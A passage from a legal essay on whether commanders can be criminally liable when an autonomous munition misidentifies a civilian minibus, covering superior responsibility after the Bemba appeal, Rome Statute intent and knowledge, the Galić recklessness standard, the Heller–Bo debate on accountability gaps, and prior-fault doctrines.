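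A commander who loses contact with soldiers can still have effective control over them, because effective control includes the ability to repress crimes or report them. A commander who loses touch with a platoon overnight, for example, can have the culprits arrested in the morning. That is not possible with the munition that hit the minibus, because it no longer exists.

In their seventh indicator, the trial judges treat a commander's control over weapons as evidence of control over the fighters who use them. They do not seem to have thought of weapons as possible subordinates.

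### What the appeal judges said about a remote commander

The appeals chamber of the International Criminal Court (2018) reversed Bemba's conviction by three votes to two. The majority found serious errors in the trial judges' conclusion that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures, which is the fifth element, but did not decide that he had lacked effective control.

The majority reasoned that a commander's duty is limited by their material ability, since nobody is to blame for failing to do what they had no power to do. Bemba's troops were fighting in a foreign country, and the majority found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced as a "remote commander". For instance, one witness had explained that an inquiry into the troops' conduct included Central African members because they could find addresses, speak the language and talk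 to local people more easily than the Congolese could. Bemba also said he had written to the Central African prime minister asking for an international commission of inquiry. The prosecutor had not disputed this, but the trial judges never addressed it.

The appeal judgment also warned against judging commanders in hindsight. A commander need not take every possible measure, and may weigh the drawbacks of each and choose the one that least disrupts operations, provided that it can reasonably be expected to work. A court must identify the specific measures that were available and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken, not just set the crimes beside a list of things that the commander might have done.

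Bemba's distance from his troops reduced what the law could require of him but did not end his duties, and the majority accepted that he had kept some ability to investigate. Partial loss of control affects which measures were reasonable. The third element is missing only if the commander had no material ability to prevent, repress or report the crimes.

If the doctrine applied to munitions, both points would help the brigade commander. No measure was available after the jamming. For the period before launch, a prosecutor would have to show which option a careful commander would have chosen with the information the brigade had, whether a smaller area, a shorter flight time or a clearer day. Showing that these options existed would not be enough. The test is demanding, but a prosecutor might meet it if the staff knew that the enemy was jamming links in the area.

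### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that the effective control test can apply to autonomous cyber weapons, and most of their reasoning would apply equally to a drone. A commander's relation to such a weapon, they say, "resembles and replicates" the relation to soldiers, because both act inside an organised system of command. Soldiers also make their own decisions, and we still call them subordinates. The main difference is that a commander controls soldiers through personal and institutional means and weapons through technical ones. Most of the ten indicators therefore apply to weapons too, since a commander can give a weapon instructions, monitor it, change its task, replace it or withdraw it.

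They accept that control over a weapon can fail. The weapon may act too fast, send back more data than anyone can follow, or be out of reach. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, was out of reach because the plant's network had no connection to the internet, so the people who had released the worm could not communicate with it. Control is also absent if a weapon goes "rogue" and pursues a goal outside its orders. A weapon that carries out an order wrongly because it has misread its data has not gone rogue. On their account, the munition that mistook a minibus for an armoured vehicle was still acting within the commander's orders, but how much control the commander had over it is open to question.

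Spadaro rejects the comparison between autonomous weapons and subordinates. Commanders choose where, when and for how long to use every weapon, but that does not make weapons their subordinates. A weapon is a tool, whereas effective control applies to people who have legal duties of their own. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment deters some of those whom training does not reach, but neither applies to a machine. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but argues that this does not make the weapon a soldier in law. The UN expert group on these weapons has also warned against describing them in human terms.

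Spadaro also argues from the duty to punish. Article 28 requires superiors to repress crimes and submit them to the authorities, but a commander can never discipline a munition or send it for trial. Since effective control is the ability to carry out these duties, Spadaro concludes that a commander cannot have effective control over a machine. Buchan and Tsagourias partly answer this by pointing to the Bemba trial judges, who defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back. On that definition, a commander can repress a weapon's wrongdoing by repairing it or taking it out of service. This is a fair reading of the word, but repairing or withdrawing a weapon is closer to maintenance than to criminal justice.

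The harder problem for their theory is that the first element requires a crime. A munition can perform the physical act of attacking civilians, but the crime also requires a mental element. Buchan and Tsagourias first consider whether a machine might also satisfy the mental element, for example by "knowing" from its programming that an attack will destroy the target. They prefer the view that the physical act suffices, because an attack is wrongful for the harm it does and not for anyone's attitude to it. They add that a superior need not know who the culprits are, that superiors must step in before a crime is complete, and that a superior remains liable when the subordinate has a mental impairment. They give most weight to the argument that superior responsibility punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty, not for their subordinates' crimes.

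These arguments are weaker than they look. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that if the prosecution need not identify the culprits, it need not prove their state of mind either. But a court can find that unidentified soldiers from a particular unit looted a house, and infer their intent from how they did it. In the Bemba case, the International Criminal Court's trial judges allowed the prosecution to identify perpetrators by their unit, yet still treated the perpetrators' mental state as something to examine. They also cited a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that the prosecution must establish the existence of culpable subordinates.

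The argument that commanders are liable for neglecting their own duty adds little. The Yugoslavia tribunal took that view in its 2005 Halilović judgment, but the Bemba trial judges read Article 28 as making commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes. Even in Halilović, the commander's duty is to prevent and punish crimes, so there must still be a crime.

Spadaro therefore describes current law better, more because there is no underlying crime than because a weapon is difficult to punish. Some lawyers would change the law, for instance by recognising "digital subordinates".

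### When the operator has an excuse, and when there is no crime

The munition cannot commit the underlying crime, so a prosecutor has to look for one committed by someone who handled it. If the operator is not guilty, whether the commander can still be liable depends on why.

Suppose an operator deliberately enters the outline of a minibus as the target profile, while a mental illness has destroyed their ability to understand that the attack is wrong. The operator intended to kill civilians, so the crime has both its physical act and its mental element, and the illness excuses only the operator. Spadaro reports legal scholar Chantal Meloni's view that the superior stays liable for failing to prevent the crime or refer it to the authorities, though not for failing to punish someone the law exempts from punishment. A brigade commander who knew of the operator's plan and left them at the console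 could not use the illness as a defence.

In the minibus case as first described, the operators entered the profile of an armoured vehicle and believed the munitions would attack such vehicles. They need no excuse, because they did not intend to attack civilians or know that they would. If no charge with a lower mental element fits, they committed no crime, and the commander cannot be liable for failing to prevent or punish one. Spadaro draws the same conclusion for any weapon so autonomous that its operator cannot form the required mental element.

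Buchan and Tsagourias conflate the two situations when they use the example of mental impairment to show that a physical act is enough. Spadaro replies that an excuse is exceptional and depends on a particular person's circumstances, whereas a machine can never form intent. The case of the ill operator also still involves somebody's intention to kill, unlike a misidentification.

A justification would clear both people. If an operator's attack was lawful self-defence, it was not wrongful, and the commander had nothing to prevent.

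### What the plea of no control achieves

If the munition is a subordinate, as Buchan and Tsagourias argue, the prosecution must prove that the commander had effective control over it. With the link jammed, the prosecution probably can't, and the commander is not liable as a superior. This defence becomes easier as weapons become more independent, so the theory is least useful for the weapons people most want it to cover. Buchan and Tsagourias concede that the doctrine faces serious challenges at the highest levels of autonomy. They add that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon in a setting where they had no control over it, could not reliably predict its behaviour or had not tested it. This is a sensible standard of care, but they offer it as part of what a commander should have known, and proof of knowledge does not make up for a lack of effective control.

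If Spadaro is right that the munition is only a weapon, superior responsibility does not cover the commander's relation to it. No prosecutor could then charge the commander as the munition's superior, and pleading the lack of a superior's effective control over it would not answer a charge based on the commander's own use of the weapon.

The Rome Statute requires effective control over forces, and the brigade commander's control over the launch crew is easy to show. The prosecution's problem is that it cannot point to a crime by the crew. Much of the writing on autonomous weapons misses this. Justice in Conflict, for example, says that when no human is in the loop, it becomes nearly impossible to show the effective control that the Statute requires.

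On either view, the commander is not liable as the munition's superior but may still be liable for carrying out or ordering an unlawful attack. That charge does not require proof of effective control over subordinates, so disproving such control is no defense to it. The jamming may still be relevant as evidence of what the commander intended or knew.

### Liability for people who misuse the weapon

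Superior responsibility still applies in full to the people around the weapon. Suppose a sane operator sets the munitions to target minibuses out of hatred for the people who travel in them. A jammed link to the munitions does not change the commander's liability for what the operator does. If the commander knew or should have known of the plan and did not stop the launch, they are liable for failing to prevent a crime by a person under their effective control. If the commander finds out only afterwards, they must punish the operator or report the case.

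The same reasoning can extend to programmers. Spadaro holds that the superior of a programmer or developer could be liable if a court can attribute a war crime to that person. This would require proof of the person's mental element, a causal link between their work and the attack, and a connection with the armed conflict. Buchan and Tsagourias think a programmer might share command over the weapon, but only in exceptional cases where the programmer makes the final decisions about how it operates.

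The duty to prevent crimes also tells commanders what to do before anything goes wrong. Spadaro derives several measures from the case law:

- **Train.** Operators should know how the weapon works, how it may malfunction and how to deactivate it. Commanders need to understand it well enough to judge whether they can use it lawfully in the conditions they face.
- **Limit.** Commanders can decide how much autonomy a mission allows, and restrict the area and time in which the weapon operates.
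- **Report.** They should obtain reports on the attacks that the weapon carries out, so that they can have it reprogrammed if necessary.
- **Stand down.** After a failure that could recur, they may have to take the weapon out of use until someone has fixed it.

Buchan and Tsagourias add that commanders should install available updates that help a weapon tell civilian from military targets, and should not allow automatic updates that could make it less lawful. If nobody can reach a cyber weapon on an enemy network, they suggest the commander may have to warn the enemy about it.

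Buchan and Tsagourias also consider an officer who takes over a weapon that killed civilians under the previous commander. The courts have refused to hold new commanders liable for failing to punish crimes committed before they took command. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, and think the new commander should reassess the weapon, reprogram it or withdraw it. This is sound advice for a brigade that still stocks the same model of munition, even if one rejects the theory behind it.

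Spadaro says that a first malfunction puts both commander and operator on notice. A commander who then fails to prevent further crimes can become liable, but only if an operator commits a crime with the required mental element. A crew that launches the same munitions a week after the minibus strike knows that another mistake is possible, but much of the Rome Statute requires more than knowledge of a possibility. The commander who lets them launch may be breaching the duty to stand the weapon down without being criminally liable as a superior.

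IHL also requires many of the same measures as precautions by those who plan or decide on an attack. Spadaro separates the two sets of duties because they have different consequences. If a commander neglects the precautions, the state may be responsible even if no subordinate has committed a crime.

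## What a commander must know or intend to commit a war crime

A prosecutor who cannot charge the brigade commander as the munition's superior can charge them as the attacker who used the munition. The mental element is then difficult to prove, because the commander knew from tests that the munitions sometimes selected the wrong target but did not want to kill anyone in the minibus. Whether that state of mind is enough for guilt depends on the crime and the court.

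### Committing a crime through a machine

*The Combatant's Stance* (Ohlin, 2016) builds the case for this charge from trials held after the Second World War. In 1944, German soldiers and civilians on the island of Borkum beat captured American airmen as they were marched through the streets, and the airmen were then murdered at the town hall. The American prosecutor called the accused "cogs in the wheel of common design". Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, claimed he was only a cog, but his Israeli judges held that he had driven the machine. The German lawyer Claus Roxin later turned that idea into a doctrine, under which a leader commits a crime as its principal, not just as an accomplice, by using an organisation that carries out orders as a matter of course and whose members are replaceable.

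Ohlin applies Roxin's argument about bureaucracies to actual machines. Like a bureaucracy, a weapon carries out orders as a matter of course and has replaceable parts. It may have some discretion over targets, but officials have discretion too, and Roxin's leader only has to decide whether the crime happens, not every detail of how. It also does not matter whether the machine is itself to blame. Some legal systems used to require an innocent instrument, such as a child or an insane person, but the Rome Statute lets a court convict someone who commits a crime through another person whether or not that person is criminally responsible. Ohlin expects some weapons to become so sophisticated that enemy soldiers will have to attribute beliefs and goals to them to predict what they will do. On his account, the commander's liability does not depend on whether the weapons really have beliefs or goals.

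This is a good answer to Sparrow, who worried that a machine's own choice might displace the commander's responsibility. It also weakens a commander's defence of having lost control of the weapon, because the control that counts is the decision to launch. But a prosecutor doesn't need the theory for a munition that compares shapes with a target profile. The Statute's rule concerns crimes committed through another person, and a munition is not a person. An officer who orders howitzer fire can already be held responsible without a doctrine about machines. Ohlin himself cites the lawyer Marco Sassóli, who treats an autonomous weapon as an instrument like any other.

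The doctrine also fits the minibus strike badly. Roxin's leader orders a crime and the organisation carries it out, whereas the brigade commander ordered an attack on armoured vehicles and the munition hit a minibus instead. Ohlin, who recognises this problem, thinks a commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians is easy to convict but probably rare. He expects the more common defendant to have known that the weapon might carry out an unlawful attack and used it anyway.

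It is also unclear whether such a commander "directs" an attack at all. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, cites the trial of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel commander, in which International Criminal Court (ICC) judges defined directing an attack as "selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack". The brigade commander decided on the attack, but software picked the minibus. Gaeta's answer, that the physical act belongs to the weapon's user even when the weapon malfunctions, seems right. The commander selected armoured vehicles as the intended target, which satisfies the definition. But this helps the defence on the next question, because the commander did not intend to target the minibus.

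### Intent and knowledge in the Rome Statute

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise, and it defines these terms separately for conduct, consequences and circumstances. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. For example, a sniper who shoots to kill a figure in a school uniform intends the conduct (firing) and the consequence (death), and knows the circumstance (that the victim is a child).

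The phrase about the ordinary course of events matters most to a commander who foresees harm without wanting it. The ICC's appeal judges interpreted it in the 2014 case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader convicted of recruiting child soldiers and using them in combat. They noted that the Statute refers to what "will" occur, not what "may" or "could". Since nobody can be absolutely certain about the future, they set the standard at "virtual certainty". Jain reports that trial judges had read the phrase the same way earlier that year, in the case of another Congolese militia leader, Germain Katanga. Those trial judges explained that the accused must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine the consequence not occurring.

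Recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk of a harmful result, falls short of this standard. So does *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law that covers people who foresee a possible result, accept it and act anyway. Ohlin described it as unsettled whether Article 30 includes either, partly because lawyers trained in continental systems class *dolus eventualis* as a kind of intent. The Lubanga ruling leaves little room for including them. A prosecutor could still look for a crime that "provides otherwise", but the crime of attacking civilians probably doesn't, because its definition uses the word "intentionally".

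### The crime of attacking civilians

The Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking part in the fighting, and a parallel provision covers civilian objects. According to Jain, the ICC's judges treat these as crimes of conduct, so an attack can be a crime even if it kills no civilians. A civilian death is not enough to prove the crime, because the prosecution must show that the accused deliberately launched an attack against a target they knew to be civilian.

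ICC judges have disagreed about whether the word "intentionally" adds anything to the intent that Article 30 requires. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, relies on a 2008 pre-trial decision in the Katanga case to argue that crimes of this kind require direct intent, meaning that the attacker must want to hit civilians. The trial judges in the same case held in 2014 that the word adds nothing to Article 30. On the 2008 view, a commander who is certain that a munition will attack a civilian vehicle lacks the required intent unless that is the aim. The 2014 view leaves room to argue that virtual certainty is enough.

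Under Article 32, a mistake of fact clears the accused only if it negates the mental element. This mostly confirms what follows from Article 30. A gunner who mistakes a bus for a tank, for example, does not intend to attack civilians. The mistake need not be reasonable, although judges will find an absurd one hard to believe. In the Ntaganda case, the judges treated reasonableness as a question of proof and required the prosecution to show that no reasonable person could have believed the target was a fighter.

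Article 32 fits the brigade commander's case awkwardly, because the munition, not the commander, misidentified a minibus as an armoured vehicle. The commander had no belief about that minibus and correctly expected the weapon to make some errors. Their defence is that they never had the intent, not that a mistake removed it. Article 32 would help more if they had relied on the 2% error rate when smoke had raised the true rate to 30%. It would not help a commander who knew the vehicle was a civilian minibus but thought the law allowed the attack, since a mistake about the law is rarely a defence.

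### Is near certainty of a stray hit knowledge?

The chance of at least one wrong target rises quickly with the number of engagements. The table shows this chance for *n* engagements (1 − 0.98ⁿ), still assuming independent errors.

| Engagements | Expected wrong targets | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 200 | 4 | 98% |
| 342 | 6.8 | 99.9% |

The brigade commander's 55% chance of an error is not virtual certainty on any reading. For a commander who plans 200 engagements, the chance is 98%, which is at least arguably virtual certainty. At 342 engagements, it would be hard to deny that a commander who had calculated the probability was virtually certain of an error. It would be odd, however, if an officer became a war criminal just by continuing the engagements for long enough.

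Part of the answer is that the 98% figure counts wrong targets of every kind, including wrecks and farm machinery, and assumes that errors are independent. If only half of the wrong targets are civilian vehicles with people in them, the chance of attacking at least one over 200 engagements falls to about 87%. Independence matters even more. Suppose the software never errs in clear weather and errs 4% of the time in haze, and half of all days are hazy. The average error rate is still 2%, but if all 200 engagements take place on one day, the chance of at least one error is only about 50%. How certain commanders can be therefore depends on what they know about the conditions, since an error would be almost certain on a hazy day and would not happen on a clear one.

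The total also depends on how a court groups the attacks. Two hundred engagements might result from five orders, given on different days, for 40 munitions each. Each order would then carry a 55% chance. A general who approved the weapon for a whole campaign would be closest to certainty.

The chance of at least one error depends as much on the scale of an operation as on how carelessly it is run. An army that uses a weapon with a 0.1% error rate 5,000 times has a 99.3% chance of hitting at least one wrong target. That is much higher than the brigade commander's 55%, even though the army's weapon is 20 times as reliable. If near certainty of hitting some wrong target amounted to intent, the law would treat the more careful force as more culpable.

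The Statute's structure also suggests that foreseeing civilian deaths is not enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A commander who bombs a tank factory during a shift may know that civilian workers will die. That attack falls under a separate crime, which requires the expected deaths to be excessive. If foreseeing deaths were enough, the commander would be guilty of attacking civilians even when the expected deaths were not excessive, and the separate crime would be pointless.

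A prosecutor could reply that the munition aimed at the minibus itself, whereas the factory workers were only near the target. If the munition's act is legally the commander's, and the commander was virtually certain that some munition would attack a civilian vehicle, then the commander was virtually certain of attacking civilians. The 2014 reading of "intentionally" does not rule out this argument. I would not expect it to succeed over a 2% error rate, because the commander's plan is directed at tanks, and foreseeing that the plan will sometimes fail does not make those failures its purpose. The argument is much stronger when most of what the weapon attacks is civilian.

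That can happen without any change in the software. A munition might attack 98% of the tanks it sees and 2% of the civilian vehicles. In an area with 50 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, it would attack 49 tanks and one civilian vehicle on average, so 2% of its attacks would be wrong. In an area with five tanks and 500 civilian vehicles, it would attack about five tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so two-thirds of its attacks would be wrong. Bo notes more generally that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not show how the same model will perform in new circumstances. A commander who knows that the roads are full of evacuees cannot expect only 2% of attacks to be wrong, and calling the civilian vehicles stray hits would be misleading if more of them were hit than tanks.

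### Knowing that the harm will be excessive

The crime that covers the tank factory is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The Statute includes it only for international armed conflicts. It fits a commander who foresees harm without wanting it, because prosecutors do not have to prove that civilians were the intended target. It is debatable whether a hit on the wrong vehicle counts as "incidental" harm, since lawyers usually apply the term to people near a lawful target.

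Even if it does count, the Elements of Crimes, an official guide to the Statute's offences, require the commander to have judged, on the information they had at the time, that the harm would be clearly excessive, not just to have known that somebody would die. If every wrong target held nine people, as the minibus did, and all of them died, the expected toll of the brigade's operation would be about seven civilians for 39 armoured vehicles. The law sets no acceptable ratio between the two, but few judges would find that toll clearly excessive, let alone find that the commander had thought it so.

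Repeating the operation does not help the prosecution much. Over 200 engagements, the same assumptions give 36 civilian deaths for 196 armoured vehicles. The commander becomes more certain that civilians will die, but the harm does not become more excessive because the ratio is the same. The ratio changes when the mixture of vehicles changes. Over the road full of evacuees, the expected result is about 90 dead civilians for five tanks, and a commander who knew the numbers would struggle to claim they had thought this proportionate.

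### "Wilful" attacks and the Galić case

Additional Protocol I instead uses the word "wilfully". Under Article 85, wilfully making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach, and therefore a war crime, if it causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Ohlin quotes, interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, the attitude of a person who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening", and to exclude ordinary negligence, in which the person does not have the consequences in mind.

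The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo and whose troops shelled and sniped at its residents. In one incident, on 5 February 1994, a mortar shell killed more than 60 people at the Markale open-air market. According to Jain, the trial judges examined expert evidence on the shell's direction and concluded, with one judge dissenting, that it had come from territory Galić's corps held and that the gunners had aimed at the market. Because there was no military target nearby, they found that the attackers had targeted civilians either intentionally or recklessly. The appeal judges upheld the finding.

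To decide whether the brigade commander is guilty, a court would have to ask whether the risk of a wrong strike was unjustified. That depends on the importance of the targets and on whether the commander took the precautions that IHL requires. The commander appears guilty on the wording of the ICRC commentary alone, because they knew that a wrong strike was more likely than not and accepted the possibility. But the same wording would also cover any gunner who fires knowing that some shells stray, which is not considered a war crime in itself.

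Recklessness about who is at the target also differs from recklessness about whether the weapon will hit it. The gunners in the Galić case aimed at the market, so at most they could have been reckless about whether the people there were civilians. The brigade commander aimed at armoured vehicles and took the risk that the munitions would hit something else. To use Article 85, a prosecutor would have to argue that the munition made the minibus the object of an attack, that the attack was the commander's, and that recklessness about which target the munition would select is enough. Each step is defensible, but the Galić judgment does not settle the last one.

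A commander who had seen the report of an evacuation route and launched without changing the plan could realistically be convicted under Article 85. If nobody had opened the report, the fault looks more like negligence, which the ICRC commentary excludes. That defence is not quite secure, because the tribunal's judges were inconsistent about knowledge of civilian status. Jain notes that the Galić trial judges asked whether the accused should have known that the people attacked were civilians, while other judges asked whether it was impossible not to have known.

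The ICC cannot simply adopt the lower standard, because its Statute uses the word "intentionally". It often refers to the Yugoslavia tribunal's judgments, but they do not bind it. A commander is more likely to be judged by the recklessness standard in a national court that applies Article 85 or follows the tribunal's view of customary law. The ICC might therefore acquit a commander whom a national court would convict for the same order.

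### Proving what the commander knew

Commanders rarely admit that they intended to kill civilians, so courts infer intent from the evidence. Jain compares this with an ordinary murder trial, in which a jury can conclude from a stab wound to the stomach that the attacker meant to kill. In war crimes cases, judges have considered the weapon, the number and status of the victims, the absence of military targets and the failure to take precautions. For an autonomous weapon, Jain would add what the user knew about its performance and limits, and the circumstances in which they used it.

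Jain argues that this practice narrows the responsibility gap, because a court can infer what the commander must have known from what they did know. It must have been impossible for a reasonable commander in that position not to realise that civilians would be attacked; showing that one should have realised it is not enough. The accused can also rebut the inference. Jain accepts that only the most egregious cases will qualify. A single wrong hit by 40 munitions, in an area that the staff had reason to think empty, falls far short, but sending them over the evacuation route with a known two-thirds error rate might qualify.

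Jain admits that this method treats the worst recklessness as if it were intent. Jain defends it with the example of a soldier who is 99%, 95% or 90% certain that using a system will lead to an attack on a civilian target, and says that only a "rigidly doctrinaire" idea of intent would deny that this soldier intends the attack. Similarly, when people avoid asking a question because they do not want to know the answer, English law treats them as having known it. That rule could well apply to a commander who left the test report unopened for the same reason.

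Jain is right that no sharp line separates 95% certainty from 100%. But the commander with 200 planned engagements is 98% certain only that some error will occur in a long series of attacks on tanks. A soldier who shells a building they are 98% certain is a school has that certainty about the target itself. The objection to convicting the commander therefore doesn't depend on 98% being too low. Jain's argument works for the soldier and for the commander in the evacuation route case, but not for one who uses a fairly reliable weapon many times.

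The 98% also should not be compared with the standard of proof, which is how sure the judges must be about what the commander knew. Jain notes that people who put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt usually choose 90% to 95%. Judges can be entirely sure that a commander knew of a 2% risk.

The ICC's prosecutor has issued a policy on new technology, but it concerns cyber operations. The ICCBA, a bar association for lawyers who practise at the court, objected that the passage on Article 30 in the *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) did not sufficiently address semi-autonomous or opaque AI. It suggested adding the use of autonomous systems for indiscriminate attacks as an example. Christine Carpenter also found the draft unclear about AI and the mental element, according to a symposium summary by the NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore. The final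 policy, published on 3 December 2025, affirms that the Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace, according to the American Society of International Law. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* adds that the policy does not expand the court's jurisdiction. A prosecutor's policy cannot amend Article 30, so even an explicit passage on autonomous weapons would not lower the standard for convicting a commander.

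### Are machine errors different from soldiers' mistakes?

If the brigade commander is acquitted, nobody is criminally responsible for the nine deaths. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) denies that this problem is special to machines. Heller is a professor of international law who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes. He argues that a gap in accountability is an objection to autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists when armies use human soldiers.

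The existing gap in criminal responsibility is wide. A soldier commits no war crime by attacking a civilian vehicle in the sincere belief that it is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually misidentify targets less often, which would reduce such deaths.

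Bo, who was also first author on *Retaining Human Responsibility*, agrees that the gap exists but doesn't think it is inevitable. She thinks the word "mistake" often conceals failures of the whole targeting process. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how an analyst can blame the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander blames the intelligence, until everyone involved feels innocent. AI adds more people and stages to the targeting process.

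Bo also doubts that anyone can clearly compare human and machine errors, because armies mostly use AI in combination with people. One of her examples is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as potential targets. A source told +972 Magazine that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. When such a strike kills the wrong person, it is hard to say whether the human or the machine made the mistake. Bo adds that reliable statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

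In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) defends the comparison between machines and soldiers on empirical grounds. He argues that tests cannot reproduce every battlefield for either, and that no exercise can expose soldiers to a realistic fear of death. Telling a pickup from a tank, he says, is the same task for both. He concedes that in some settings, such as close fighting in cities, machines may not match soldiers for decades, if ever. He does not discuss criminal responsibility in the rejoinder, so he leaves Bo's argument on that point unanswered.

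Heller is right about the single honest mistake. Under the Rome Statute, a soldier who mistakes a minibus for a tank is in much the same position as a commander whose munition does so, because neither intends to attack civilians. The comparison is less help in deciding whether soldiers or machines leave the larger responsibility gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers pick the wrong target 40 times in 1,000 engagements and are culpable in four of those cases, perhaps because they fired without caring who was there. That leaves 36 wrong attacks with no one to blame. If machines pick the wrong target 20 times and no one is culpable, the number of attacks without a culprit falls from 36 to 20, but the proportion rises from 90% to 100%. Heller's test favours the machines if what matters is the number of victims left without a culprit. Someone who thinks the guilty should answer for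 what they do may care more about the loss of four prosecutions, although those four attacks may have disappeared too.

Heller also argues that having many people involved can make it easier to find someone responsible. He imagines a weapon that kills policemen because it mistakes their uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know of the flaw, but the programmer did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime. The example does not work as described because an accomplice's liability depends on a principal who committed the crime, as Ohlin points out, and here the officer lacked the required intent and the weapon cannot have any. The Rome Statute also generally requires an aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, not merely to know of a flaw.

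Heller's confidence rests partly on customary law's broader standard. He writes that there is no gap when a person activates a weapon knowing that a war crime "could result", which he calls recklessness. He acknowledges in a footnote that the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge for direct liability, while recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law. His claim is therefore plausible for a court that applies the Galić standard, but not for the ICC. It also leaves out the case Ohlin expects to be most common.

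Bo predicts that courts dealing with attacks by AI-enabled weapons will shift the mental element from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, and will ask whether the user could foresee and understand the danger of unintended harm. She also expects more charges for omissions, because people will increasingly supervise attacks instead of carrying them out. These changes would bring the law closer to what commanders decide when they release such weapons. But at the time of her reply, no one had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon. ICC judges also have limited freedom to make these changes, because Article 22 of the Statute forbids them to extend a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

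## Fault in the decision to deploy the weapon

A commander can be to blame for the deaths in the minibus without having intended them. Before the launch, the commander chose the weapon, the number to release, the search area and the hour, with a staff to consult and nothing yet in the air. The main reply to the defence that the commander had no control is that the fault lies in those choices. On this view, the commander was helpless when the munition dived at the minibus, but had accepted that helplessness in advance and could foresee what might result.

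### Drunk drivers and earlier choices

Criminal lawyers call this prior fault. Suppose a man drinks all evening, drives home and hits a cyclist because he is too drunk to steer. He could not have avoided the collision in that state, but few courts would acquit him for that reason. Lawyers in continental Europe explain why with the doctrine of *actio libera in causa*, Latin for an action that is free in its cause. The driver had lost control of himself by the time he hit the cyclist, but he had freely chosen to drink. The doctrine applies only if he was to blame for getting drunk, so it would not cover a man whose friends had secretly spiked his drink. He must also have intended the later harm or been able to foresee it, which is doubtful if he gave his car keys to a neighbour before he started drinking.

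The same reasoning covers people who did not cause their own incapacity. In 1955 Emil Decina, who knew that he had epileptic seizures, was driving alone through Buffalo, New York, when he had a seizure and killed four children. The state's highest court let the prosecution go ahead because he had chosen to drive knowing that a seizure could come at any time. The brigade commander is more like Decina than like the drunk driver, because the enemy did the jamming but the commander launched the munitions where jamming was likely.

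Philosophers call this method "tracing". John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who made it part of a well-known theory of responsibility in the 1990s, hold that people are responsible only for what they control. But if someone lacked control when the harm happened, we can trace their responsibility to an earlier moment when they had it. Someone who uses tracing can therefore accept the commander's first premise, that blame requires control and foresight, but rejects the second, that only control and foresight during the attack count.

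*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) turns the idea into a procedure. A patient can write an advance care directive stating which treatments doctors may give if the patient later cannot decide. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders and experts decide, without time pressure, what a weapon may do when events move too fast for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay alert. They would prepare by watching simulations of fast weapons slowed down and slow ones sped up. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because patients take risks with their own bodies, while the people in the minibus agreed to nothing. A directive also covers only the situations its writers thought of.

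A prosecutor may not need the doctrine of prior fault (*actio libera in causa*). In 1996 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that it could convict a drunk driver who had killed two border officers of negligent homicide without the doctrine, because drinking when he knew he would drive was itself a careless act that caused the deaths. The commander's case is simpler. Drinking only prepares the way for driving, whereas an order to launch is the commander's own part in the attack, and the commander gives it sober and with full knowledge of the facts. A closer comparison is a lorry driver who releases the handbrake at the top of a hill, since being unable to stop the lorry halfway down would not excuse him.

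### How the launch can break the law

Most of an attacker's duties under IHL apply before the launch. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and its detailed rules apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to verify targets and minimise civilian harm, including in their choice of weapons and tactics.

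States disagreed about the meaning of "feasible" when they negotiated the article. West (2024) recounts in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* that some delegations, including the British, took it to mean whatever was practically possible in the circumstances, including circumstances that affected the operation's success. The official commentary describes this reading as too broad because it could put the mission ahead of protecting civilians. On either reading, asking for a weapon's test results before launching it is feasible unless the attack cannot wait.

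Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack, even after launch, if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. When jamming cuts the link to the munitions, the commander can no longer do this and can reasonably say that the duty has lapsed. The duties that applied at launch remain, however. A commander who expects to be unable to cancel has more reason to check the area beforehand, and to reduce its size and the time the munitions spend over it.

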